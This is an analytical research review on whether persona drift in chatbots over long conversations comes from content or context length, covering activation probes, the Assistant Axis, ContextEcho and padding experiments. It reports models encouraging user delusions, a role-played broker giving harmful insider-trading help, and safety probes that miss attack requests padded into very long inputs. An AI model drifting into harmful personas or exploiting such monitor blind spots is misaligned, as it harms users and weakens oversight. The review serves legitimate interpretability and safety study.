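Activations also carry information about how much text is still to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in a reply. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school math problems, the probe was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median and 44 for estimating the length once, at the end of the prompt, and then counting down. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate jumped by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", though the probe may simply have learned to respond to that word.

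The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. Depending on the sign and strength of the addition, the average reply shrank from 227 tokens to 155 or grew to 283. They did not try random directions, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

These results concern the length of a single reply, not of a conversation, but they matter for persona scores that average activations over a reply. Averaged over a reply, the number of tokens remaining is about half the reply's length. If a model's replies shrink from 400 tokens to 100 over a conversation, that average falls from 200 to 50, and the averaged activation should move along the remaining-length direction. A score read only at the last token avoids this problem because the number of tokens remaining is always about zero there.

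### How overlap produces false drift

Suppose an activation is the sum of a content part c and a position part p(t), where t is the token's position. Its persona score is

score = c · v + p(t) · v.

The second term can change as the conversation grows even if c stays the same. It is the projection of p(t) onto v, so its size is the norm of p(t) times the cosine of the angle between p(t) and v, which is zero when they are at right angles.

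That angle has to be measured for each persona direction, but Song and Zhong's figures allow a rough estimate. The table assumes that a persona direction overlaps with position as much as the average document does, and that the activation has a norm of 100 after subtracting the global average.

| Model and text | Norm of position part | Cosine | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | 84 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
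| Llama 2, web text | 14 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 7 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2, code | 21 | 0.19 | 4.0 |

The contributions are similar in the two models. They would be large enough to matter next to the 4-point gap between the default assistant and a typical role in the earlier invented example. The estimate is crude, because the norms compare each part only along its strongest direction and the cosines vary widely between layers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random persona direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with position, and the contribution for Llama 2 on web text would be only 0.2.

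The Assistant Axis may partly track token position. Its role-playing responses all followed a system prompt, while some of the default ones had none, so the role-playing tokens probably came slightly later in the input on average. Subtracting the role-playing average from the default average would then leave a small component pointing from later positions to earlier ones. Later tokens would score lower on the axis, which is also how persona drift would appear. However, the average difference in position is probably only a few dozen tokens, and because the position component follows a curve, its direction over that range may not hold over thousands of tokens.

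Removing one direction may not eliminate position effects. When Ruscio and colleagues projected out the single direction that best predicted position, the leakage of absolute position into attention fell by only 3%.

### Norm against position

Few studies have directly measured how the activation norm changes with token position over thousands of tokens. Norm growth is well documented across layers, where *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as exponential. Dong and colleagues followed positional vectors to 8,192 tokens, but they compared directions, not norms.

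The first token is better studied, and its norm differs greatly by model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found peaks of 310 times the usual norm in Llama 3.1 8B and 11 times in Gemma 3 12B. Ruscio and colleagues found a ratio of about 14 in the models they measured. The choice of layer probably explains some of the gap, since the peak of 310 was at layer 2. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models Ruscio and colleagues measured, the first token's norm stays near 594 from layer 5 to layer 20 while other tokens' norms generally grow, so the ratio should be highest in early layers.

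Such differences can change a study's conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* pools activations over tokens and compares each model with a reference value. Only Gemma 3 12B was above the reference, and rescaling each token to the same norm before pooling moved it below.

These results do not establish whether the norm for ordinary tokens in a chatbot's replies rises or falls between the first turn and the fiftieth.

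### Detectors trained on short inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that failed on long inputs. They trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

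| Probe | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attention-trained, highest-scoring tokens | 8% | 0% | 2% | 44% |

The way the probes combined tokens can explain most of the pattern, so the results don't show that long inputs distort activations until a direction learned on short ones stops working. A 200-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens supplies 0.02% of a plain average, so a linear probe applied to that average would miss the request even if its activations were the same as in a short prompt. A probe that takes the highest token score is more likely to give a false positive on a long input, because more tokens give more chances for a harmless one to score high by accident.

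Two other results support this explanation. An attention probe that also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, so the relevant information was still present in the activations, though training this probe took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues also reduced the miss rate to 3%, with 1.2% false alarms, using a probe that trained only on short prompts but took the highest average over ten-token windows.

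A persona monitor could fail in the same ways. If it averaged over the whole conversation, a late change of character would barely change the score. If it reported the lowest score so far, that number could fall but never rise as the conversation went on. Even without drift, if the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected minimum would be 1.2 standard deviations below the mean after 5 turns and 2.2 below after 50. Scoring each reply separately avoids both problems, because the number of tokens used for each score does not grow with the conversation.

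## Persona scores tracked over simulated conversations

In the study that introduced the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues scored each reply separately in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They wanted to learn which conversations cause persona drift, not to measure length effects, but comparing the domains at the same turn gives some evidence about length.

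### How the researchers ran the conversations

For each domain, the researchers wrote five user personas, such as a perfectionist graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night when no therapist is available. The language model Kimi K2 proposed 20 topics for each persona, or 100 per domain. Three models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the user in separate runs, so that the results would not depend on a single model's behavior. Each simulated user talked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A person checked that every transcript seemed natural.

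Lu and colleagues told the simulated user to keep most messages to two sentences and to move to a related request when the current topic was exhausted. They gave the chatbots no system prompt. For each turn number, they averaged the reply activations at a middle layer over all conversations that reached that turn, then projected the average onto the axis. They left out turn numbers that fewer than ten conversations reached.

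They repeated the analysis with role PC1, the direction along which the role vectors vary most, which they found by principal component analysis. Bards and ghosts are at one end of this direction, and evaluators and consultants are at the other. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the two directions are similar but not identical.

### Scores in each domain

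Scores on the Assistant Axis drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the default assistant's range. They ended much lower in therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in all three chatbots with all three simulated users, though the details varied. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophy and least in writing.

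On role PC1, therapy and philosophy scores either fell during the conversation or were low from the start. Writing scores sometimes started low and then rose, while coding scores showed no sign of drift. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Assistant Axis*, describes coding conversations as staying "firmly in Assistant territory".

The slight drift in coding conversations appeared on the Assistant Axis but not on role PC1, and it could be an effect of conversation length. Every role response followed a system prompt but only some default responses did, so the axis may contain a small position component. Role PC1 should contain less of this component because it compares roles only with each other. However, the two directions can be up to 45 degrees apart, so they could also give different results for reasons unrelated to position.

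### Comparing domains at the same turn

If length alone lowered the scores, every domain would have fallen by a similar amount by turn 15. Coding can serve as a rough baseline. Suppose the score falls by 1 point in coding and 6 in therapy (invented numbers). A length effect common to both would explain about 1 of the 6 points, and the other 5 would come from content or from an interaction between content and length.

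Technical questions tend to keep scores high, but a constant effect would raise the whole coding curve without flattening it. Coding requests could hide a length effect only if they became increasingly assistant-like as the conversation went on. The coding topics also had some emotional content, which could have caused the slight drift. In one, a student is anxious because a partner is counting on them and the teaching assistants are busy.

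Conversations with the same number of turns can differ in their number of tokens. The user's messages were short, so the length of a conversation depended mostly on the chatbot's replies. If coding replies averaged 600 tokens, therapy replies 250 and user messages 40, a coding conversation would reach 9,600 tokens by turn 15 and a therapy conversation 4,350. Coding conversations would then have drifted less despite being longer, which would be further evidence against length as the explanation for drift.

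The opposite is also possible, perhaps in philosophy, where replies could have been unusually long. Even so, a modest difference in tokens probably could not explain the gap. When reply lengths are steady, the context is about twice as long at turn 14 as at turn 7, yet coding scores stayed in the assistant range throughout. Length alone should therefore not push scores far below coding's in a domain with twice as many tokens.

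Gemma 2 may be an exception. Google trained it on contexts of up to 8,192 tokens. Fifteen exchanges of 550 tokens would exceed that limit, and positional signals can change abruptly beyond it.

Lu and colleagues report no token counts, norms by turn or length-matched baseline in their description of these conversations or the accompanying appendix. They measured the average norm on a separate set of chats to scale their steering vectors. The documentation for their code describes a projection onto the axis and mentions no correction for length or position. They have released the axes and some example transcripts, so other researchers could count the tokens in those conversations and compute cosine scores.

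### Drift without a system prompt

The chatbots had no system prompt, and their assistant character came from training. The drift here therefore cannot be explained by dilution of a system prompt, which may have caused the drift that Li and colleagues observed.

Other early text could still lose influence. The chatbot's first reply is usually assistant-like, and its share of attention should shrink as later exchanges accumulate. In a therapy conversation, that attention would shift to text that scores lower on the axis, and the score would fall, whereas in a coding conversation it would shift to further technical text, and the score would barely change. Dilution could therefore produce different curves in different domains, but only because their text differs. Under the earlier breakdown of an observed change, this would be an interaction between content and length.

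### Predicting the score from the latest message

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicts the score of the reply. They used a small separate model to turn each message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and fitted a linear regression for each chatbot. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the score but only 10% of the variance in its change since the previous reply.

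Grouping similar messages showed which kinds led to high or low scores. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and how-to questions kept the score high. The score was low after users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded that it describe its experiences or asked for a specific authorial voice.

The user's latest message would not predict the persona score so well if the score depended mainly on length. The predictions are accurate partly because a message reveals its domain, but the domain is part of the content.

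The low figure for change is much less informative, because a change depends on two messages and the regression used only the later one. Suppose that messages explain a share F of the variance in scores, that the rest is independent noise, and that the contributions of successive messages have a correlation ρ. The share of variance in the change that the latest message can explain is then

R² = F(1 − ρ)² / (2F(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − F)).

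With F at 0.65, the expected value is only 0.33 when successive messages are unrelated, and 0.10 when their correlation ρ is 0.55. The measured 10% is therefore about what we would see if content explained everything except noise. But a steady decline caused by length would also be hard to predict from any message, because the score would drop by the same amount at every turn.

The regression does not rule out a large length effect. If turn number explained all of the variance that the messages did not (23% to 47%), a steady decline over 15 turns could total 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations of the scores. This is an upper limit, because noise and earlier messages must explain some of that variance. However, the embeddings may also encode turn number indirectly, since opening messages usually introduce a problem and later ones follow up on it. Adding turn number and token count to the regression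 would show how much variance they explain beyond the message itself.

### Scores and harmful answers at a fixed length

Persona scores can differ between replies about grief and replies about software even if the persona has not changed, because the replies use different words and activations reflect subject and syntax as well as persona. To see whether low scores were related to behavior, Lu and colleagues compared them with the rate of harmful answers in two-turn conversations.

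One experiment combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 first turns with a wide range of scores. It then paired each first turn with 440 different harmful requests as second turns, such as a question about ransomware, and used a judge model to label the answers. The correlation between the first reply's score and the rate of harmful answers in the second turn was 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, with higher rates for scores further from the assistant end. The score therefore explained about 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

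Every conversation had the same number of turns, so growth in context cannot explain the relationship between persona scores and harmful answers. Replies that scored near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. When replies scored far from that end, how often the answers were harmful depended heavily on the role. For example, the angel and the demon had similar scores, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

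This result supports using the axis to measure behavior in short conversations, but it does not show what a low score means at turn 15. In the two-turn test, low scores came from prompts that told the model to play a role. If length lowered a score without changing the model's character, a risk estimate based on short conversations would be too high for long ones.

An intervention called activation capping gives some evidence from longer conversations. At several layers, it raises any score below a threshold τ to that threshold:

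new h = h + max(τ − h · v, 0) × v.

The researchers replayed several conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged delusions or isolation, using the same user messages but with capping switched on. The chatbot gave more cautious replies and suggested talking to other people. The scores therefore affect what the model writes in long conversations too. But pushing a model toward the assistant end also makes it safer in single-turn tests, so the replays do not show what had lowered the scores.

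The threshold came from answers to single questions. If norms shrank in long conversations, positive scores would fall below it more often, and capping would intervene even when the model's character had not changed.

### Users who change during the conversation

If the score depends mostly on the latest message, a declining curve may mean that users write different things at turn 12 than at turn 2. The simulated users had reason to change what they wrote, because their instructions described the purpose of the conversation as "evoking interesting persona behavior" and gave them a mood as well as a topic. In a case study of delusions, the user asks Qwen about AI consciousness, then rejects its cautious answers, and later mentions that family members are worried. The score falls as the user's messages become more extreme.

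This is a real effect of content, but it can occur without a gradual change in the model's character. The same late message might have produced the same low score at the start of the conversation. Ordinary users may also push less hard or less consistently than a model with these instructions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations may not be fully realistic and suggest a study with human users, especially to check the trend toward drift.

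The later averages also omit conversations that ended early. With three simulated users, four domains and 100 topics, each chatbot received at most 18,000 messages, and the regression used 15,000. If those were all the messages one chatbot received, its conversations averaged 12.5 turns.

In another case study, the user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the score started far from the assistant end. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Late in the conversation, it returned to the assistant range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

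A length effect that always lowers scores cannot explain the recovery, but attention dilution might explain part of it. As the conversation grew, the opening instruction to play a broker would have received less attention, so Qwen could have drifted back to its default character. The scores also rose and fell with individual questions, which is better evidence that content affects them, although it comes from a single conversation.

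### Norm and persona information over 15 turns

The conversations above don't show whether norms change over 15 turns. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked this in smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B) in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*. They gave each model 30 personas through system prompts and ran 600 conversations of 15 turns, reading the activations at the last token before each reply. They found no steady trend in the average norm across eight turn numbers from 1 to 15 that could plausibly have caused their main results.

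This is some reason to doubt that a shrinking norm explains drift over 15 turns, but it does not directly test the Assistant Axis scores, which come from larger models and averages over whole replies. Finding no steady trend also does not rule out changes of a few percent.

The norms averaged 783 in Qwen, 40 in Llama and 23 in Mistral at the layers used for the main results. A 2-point drop in a raw score could therefore be large in Mistral but negligible in Qwen.

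The norm showed no steady trend, but personas became harder to tell apart from activations in two of the models. Sun and colleagues found the ten directions that best separated the 30 personas across all turns, then tested how well activations along those directions identified the persona at each turn. They measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, but stayed near 0.643 in Qwen.

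In Llama, the share of the squared norm along these directions also fell, by about 18%. If the total norm stayed the same, the persona-related part of the activation became about 9% shorter. A persona score that shrank in proportion would fall from 20 to about 18. The cosine score would fall with it, so dividing by the norm would not remove this kind of change.

These conversations did have a system prompt, so its dilution could be the cause. Or the conversations may have become more alike as the models discussed the same five topics. The study has no comparison that separates these explanations. The flat result for Qwen suggests that the effect is not universal.

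### Where conversations between models end up

Studying the text of longer conversations avoids some of these problems. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* follows 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, between two copies of one model or between two different models. It measures the text rather than internal activations, using a separate model to convert each response into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.

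The separate model sees one response at a time, so the amount of earlier conversation cannot affect the measurement directly. Any change in the vectors reflects a change in what the debaters wrote. The conversation's length could still have caused that change, for example by weakening the influence of the system prompts that assigned each side its position.

When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in a region common to all the models and moved toward an end region characteristic of that model. The squared distance to the nearest other model's end region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread within the model's own region. The general pattern was the same when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing positions, and selected debates repeated with different random seeds ended in similar places.

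The end regions correspond to recognizable, stable habits that differ by model, so long conversations do not all approach the same region. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did. Nemotron became intense and agreeable, while Grok 4.1 remained argumentative.

When two different models were paired, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than the models' usual end regions. The reduction was 68% for the pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than usual. Claude Haiku moved an average of 27% of the way toward its partners' end regions. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%, though the table of pairs lists only one partner for it.

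A generic length effect alone would not produce different persona scores for the same model after the same number of turns. As with the Assistant Axis conversations, conversations with equal numbers of turns may have differed in token count. But the final responses moved toward the partner's usual style, which differences in token count would not explain.

The positions that models took in the debates are harder to interpret. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral views whichever side they started on, and the role prompt losing influence over time could have contributed to this. However, Grok kept a strongly supportive position throughout, and some GPT debaters assigned to oppose a statement came to support it, which a weaker role prompt would not predict.

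## Experiments that replace or shuffle the conversation history

Lu and colleagues compared conversations that differed in subject and probably also in token count. A cleaner test is to ask a model the same question after different histories of the same length. If meaningless text changes the answer as much as a real conversation does, length is enough to explain the change. If the real conversation changes it more, the extra change must come from its content, either alone or combined with length.

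*ContextEcho*, the benchmark built on long coding sessions, applies this method on a large scale. It began in May 2026 with three sessions and now has 57. Nearly all of its results describe what models write, and only one small experiment measures their activations.

### Forked sessions and the drift gap

The sessions came from 29 people who had used coding agents (Claude Code or Codex CLI) for their own work, including programming, writing and document editing. The researchers copied a session up to a chosen point, added one question, recorded the model's answer and discarded the copy. This let them test many points in a session without earlier questions affecting later answers.

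The 25 questions are about the model itself, such as "Are we friends?" and "Do you ever get tired?" The main comparison between models uses five questions about coding, one of which asks for the model's favorite programming language. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 without seeing the history. An answer that disclaims personal preferences scores 3, and one that simply names Python as its favorite scores 0. The scale measures only whether a model describes itself as having tastes and experiences, which is a narrow part of its character, so a model could score 0 and still be helpful and honest.

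The researchers compared each real history with a filler control, which was placeholder text with the same length and turn structure. They define the drift gap as

drift gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real history).

A positive gap means the model sounded less like its default assistant after the real history than after filler. In the earlier breakdown of an observed change, the gap contains the content effect and the interaction. The length effect cancels out if it is the same for filler and real text.

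The models received contexts much shorter than the full sessions. The main session has 9,643 steps, each a single message from the user or the agent, but the researchers describe a typical history as about 30,000 characters, or roughly 7,500 tokens. Their tests on all 57 sessions used a fixed-size window, and their setup for Qwen 3 32B allowed at most 24,576 tokens, including the reply. A test at step 8,800 therefore differs from one at step 100 mainly in which text the model receives, not in how much. The results cannot show what happens at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

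### Gaps across models, sessions and judges

The researchers tested 23 models on the main session, all but one of them at 12 points. The table gives average scores on the five coding questions for seven of the models.

| Model | After filler | After real history | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (one point only) | 2.40 | 1.40 | +1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 |
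| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap averaged 0.44 and was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted its size.

Llama 3.3 70B and Opus 4.1 both had near-zero drift gaps, but for different reasons. Llama scored high after both histories, so the coding session barely affected it. Opus scored below 1 even after filler, so the real history could not lower its score much. Opus may answer such questions freely in a new chat too, or the filler itself may have moved it away from its default. The drift gap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

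Across all 57 sessions, the mean gap was only +0.165, or about 5% of the scale. This mean covers a different selection of models from the 23 above, so the main session may not have been unusual. In earlier tests of Sonnet 4.5 on two other sessions, the gaps were +0.37 and +0.62.

The corpus mean changes sign under some judge models, which gave higher scores after the real histories than after filler. Judges agreed more closely on the main session. At one late point, the average gap over 19 models was +0.32 with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 as the judge, although the two gave the same score to only 61% of the answers.

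Results for individual models were unreliable when the samples were small. DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00 under both judges with five answers per history, but +0.44 under one judge and +0.54 under the other with 125. The large gaps in models such as Haiku 4.5 persisted in larger samples, but the mean of 0.165 is weak evidence of a general effect because its sign changes with the judge.

In one test that needed no judge, the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to output a single shell command and nothing else. At a late point in the main session, its output was 13.8 times as long after the real history as after filler. When the instruction specified the exact form of the answer, such as yes or no, its outputs were the same length after both histories. The other Claude models tested also wrote much more after the real history, while models from other developers that did not share Claude's style showed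 no such change. The content of the history clearly affected the Claude models, but the effect may be a writing habit carried over from the session rather than a change in character.

### Questions that show almost no gap

The gap was close to zero in nearly all models when the researchers asked factual questions, such as "7 times 8?" It was also small for questions about the model's identity, such as "What is your name?" Over six models with clear drift, the gap averaged +0.09 on these identity questions, compared with +0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user and +0.61 on the coding questions.

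These results count against a general breakdown, in which a long session confuses the model and makes all its answers worse. They also make it unlikely that the judge scored every answer lower after a real session. They provide little evidence about length, however, because the answer to an arithmetic question such as 7 times 8 shows almost nothing of the model's manner. Length could still have a large effect on how the model talks about its feelings.

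### How early the gap appears

The researchers tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the main session to find when the gap begins. Each figure below compares 25 answers given after the real history with 25 given after filler.

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
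| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.4 for the first three models, so most of the changes after step 25 could be noise. Sonnet 4.5 showed nearly its full gap after one message. Haiku 4.5 took up to 5 steps to show a clear gap, and Sonnet 4.6 took between 5 and 25.

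The gap therefore appears early and then stays roughly level, which is not the pattern expected if the character changed gradually over hundreds of turns. If content had more effect in longer contexts, the gap would widen as the context grew. It does not visibly widen after step 25, although the context may have stopped growing long before step 1,500.

The same uncertainty affects a result about compaction, in which the coding agent replaces old messages with a summary to save space. The researchers compared scores before and after five compactions in four models, and the gap grew about as often as it shrank. If length caused the drift, a compaction that shortened the context should have reduced the drift. But if the models received about 30,000 characters both before and after, length barely changed, and the result is weak evidence about whether length caused the drift.

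### Empty, shuffled and unrelated histories

The filler comparison removes the effects that filler and real text share, so it cannot measure their size. To measure the total difference from a new chat, the researchers also asked the questions with no history. They then replaced the history with the session's own turns in a different order, and with a real session from another project.

| Comparison history | What it has in common with the real history | Gap to the real history |
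|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | +0.684 |
| Filler | Length and turn structure | +0.200 |
| Shuffled session | Length, wording and subject | About zero |
| Unrelated session | The kind of text | About zero |

*ContextEcho* doesn't state whether the first two figures cover the same models, sessions and questions. If they do, filler alone lowered the score by 0.684 − 0.200 = 0.484, or about 71% of the total departure from a new chat. The filler gap varies with the set of answers. It is +0.200 here but +0.165 for the whole corpus, and using the corpus figure would raise the share to 76%.

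Even if the share is right, it doesn't measure the effect of length. An empty chat, unlike one with filler, has no earlier text, and a model may change its manner as soon as there is some. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found a similarly early effect on factual recall, using irrelevant passages of 1 to 300 tokens. The passages reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, but the reduction stopped growing at about 50 tokens. It also stayed about the same size when the researchers moved the passage elsewhere in the prompt, so they attribute it to content rather than absolute position.

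If persona questions behave the same way, most of the 0.484 could come from the first few lines of filler, and a longer conversation would add little. Asking the questions after 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens of filler would distinguish an immediate change from one that grows with length.

The shuffled and unrelated histories test which features of the real history matter. Shuffling changes only the order of the messages. An unrelated session has a different project and user but still shows a person directing a coding agent. Both shifted behavior about as much as the true history did, so neither the sequence of events nor the details of the project seem to matter much. This leaves the kind of text, and a plausible explanation is that these transcripts contain many replies in the informal, confident style of an agent at work, and the model continues in that style.

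A scrambled conversation also produces the shift, but this does not show that the shift is an artifact, because scrambling preserves nearly all the information about how the two sides talk to each other. If length alone caused the shift, filler would produce an equally large one, but filler left the score 0.2 points closer to the new-chat level. A user at the end of a real session also receives the changed answers, whichever feature of the history caused them. The results are, however, evidence against a cumulative process in which each turn moves the model a little further from its default.

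Coding sessions may be a poor test of such a process because they have no emotional arc. Shuffling might have a larger effect on a conversation in which the user slowly becomes convinced of a delusion, because the order of those messages matters. The evidence for the content effect is also weaker than the evidence for the total shift, since it depends on the 0.2-point difference from filler, and the corresponding difference in the corpus has the opposite sign under some judges.

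The researchers could also undo the shift by adding a short reminder after the history. This was a user message of about 80 tokens, containing a sentence about the model's identity and an example of a terse reply. Scores rose to near 3 in almost all of the 23 models, even though the reminder made the context slightly longer, so any effect of length on the answers was easy to override. However, the reminder also raised scores in models that had shown no gap, which suggests that it pushes any model toward guarded answers rather than correcting drift.

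### The steering test on Qwen 3 32B

For the activation experiment, the researchers gave Qwen 3 32B the last 3,000 tokens of session history before a chosen point and recorded its projection on the Assistant Axis at layer 32. They also recorded the projection with no history. They then built a steering vector from the difference:

v = (projection with no history − projection after the history) × a,

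where a is the Assistant Axis rescaled to a length of one. While the model wrote its answers, they added 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times v to the activation of every token at that layer.

Adding a vector that points along an axis raises the projection on that axis, so the projection was almost certain to rise with the dose. The informative result is that behavior did not recover. The judge's score changed by −0.24, slightly further from the default assistant. The correlation of −0.80 is only weak evidence that steering made the answers worse. If it is a rank correlation, four values in random order would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time.

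A generic length effect could explain this result. If 3,000 tokens of any text lower the projection without changing the model's character, adding the missing amount back would correct the projection but leave the answers unchanged. Testing this requires measuring the projection after 3,000 tokens of filler. The researchers used filler of that length in a separate coding test but report no activation measurement for it. It is therefore unknown how much of the projection gap comes from content and how much from length.

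Other explanations are at least as plausible. Steering at one layer may not reproduce the model's state in a new chat, and the researchers did not check whether strong steering made the model's writing less fluent. The history may also affect answers through activations in other directions. Lu and colleagues showed with activation capping that the axis does affect behavior.

The first version of the paper concluded that the 80-token reminder does not work through the Assistant Axis. The newest version makes a smaller claim, noting that nobody measured the reminder's effect on the projection. The estimate that filler accounts for about 70% of the departure from a new chat applies only to judged answers, so it does not show how much of a fall in persona score comes from length.

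### Padding and masking a prompt

Experiments on ordinary tasks vary length more directly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split problems that models could solve in a short prompt into the evidence and the question, then lengthened the prompt with up to about 30,000 tokens of essays, blank space or masked text, which the model cannot attend to.

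| Arrangement | Tokens competing for attention | Distance from evidence to question |
|---|---|---|
| Visible padding between evidence and question | More | Longer |
| Visible padding before the evidence | More | Unchanged |
| Masked padding between evidence and question | Unchanged | Longer |

With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Similarly, a model might be able to recite its system prompt at turn fifty but no longer apply it fully, so asking it to repeat the prompt would be a poor test of whether the prompt still influences it.

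Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space, even with the evidence directly before the question. Adding 30,000 tokens of space this way lowered accuracy by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral 7B, depending on the task. When the padding was masked, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by 21 points. Du and colleagues concluded that input length harms performance regardless of what the input contains or how well the model retrieves the evidence.

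The larger, closed models were less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on a set of math problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on the math problems. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82% to about 15%, which is below the 25% that guessing would give, so Claude had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Two of the four rows for Claude contain identical figures, probably because of a copying error.

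On a coding test, Llama lost 50 points with masked padding but only 19 with visible blank space, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that masking removes a distraction. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) suggests that the model may be reacting to a gap in the text rather than to length. Masking leaves the evidence and the question thousands of positions apart with nothing between them, an arrangement that never occurs in training.

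To test the idea, Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer prompt and asked for the code. Liu varied the surrounding text but kept the prompt length and the statement's position the same. At about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B responded very differently to three kinds of padding:

- With neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), it was right at least 96% of the time.
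- With the same kinds of text masked, accuracy was 48% to 54%.
- With statements in the same format as the evidence, some giving a different code for the river, it was at most 21%.

Competing text greatly reduced the log-probability of the right answer, but length by itself had almost no effect. In the formula for attention dilution, competing text adds tokens with logits close to that of the evidence, whereas length alone adds tokens with low logits. Across five models, the share of attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in this reduction, while the logarithm of prompt length explained at most 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reduction stayed near zero until the share of attention on the evidence had fallen to about 0.35, and then rose steeply.

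*Measuring What Persists* withdrew an apparent effect of length because the padding was repetitive, but in Liu's retrieval task even padding that repeated a single sentence did almost no harm. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found little effect of neutral padding. The researchers gave models many small tasks in one prompt and lengthened each task from 136 to 326 tokens with sentences such as "The sky is blue." Success rates hardly changed when the number of tasks stayed the same.

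If a system prompt behaves like Liu's evidence, small talk should weaken it less than text that describes the assistant differently, such as a user's request to play another character. A role-play conversation could then cause much more dilution than a cooking conversation of equal length. This is still a conjecture for personas, because Liu's task tests retrieval of one exact fact, the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and a persona depends on training as well as on the prompt.

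### Is filler a fair stand-in for ordinary conversation?

Liu's results also show that two kinds of meaningless text can have very different effects. The table gives the MMLU accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with no padding and with about 4,000 tokens of padding.

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

The estimated drop in score due to length would be 1.6 points with neutral text as the control and 23.1 points with blank space. Du and colleagues chose blank space because it seemed the least distracting option, but a model rarely encounters thousands of spaces in a row, and such unusual input may itself affect the model's behavior.

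The filler in *ContextEcho* could be odd in a similar way. An early version of the paper describes it as Lorem-ipsum-style text in one place and as neutral natural prose in another. The difference matters because dozens of chat turns of placeholder Latin are unlike anything a user would write. If the filler was Latin-like, it may also have been longer in tokens than the history it replaced, because the researchers padded it to the same number of characters and such text usually takes more tokens per character than English.

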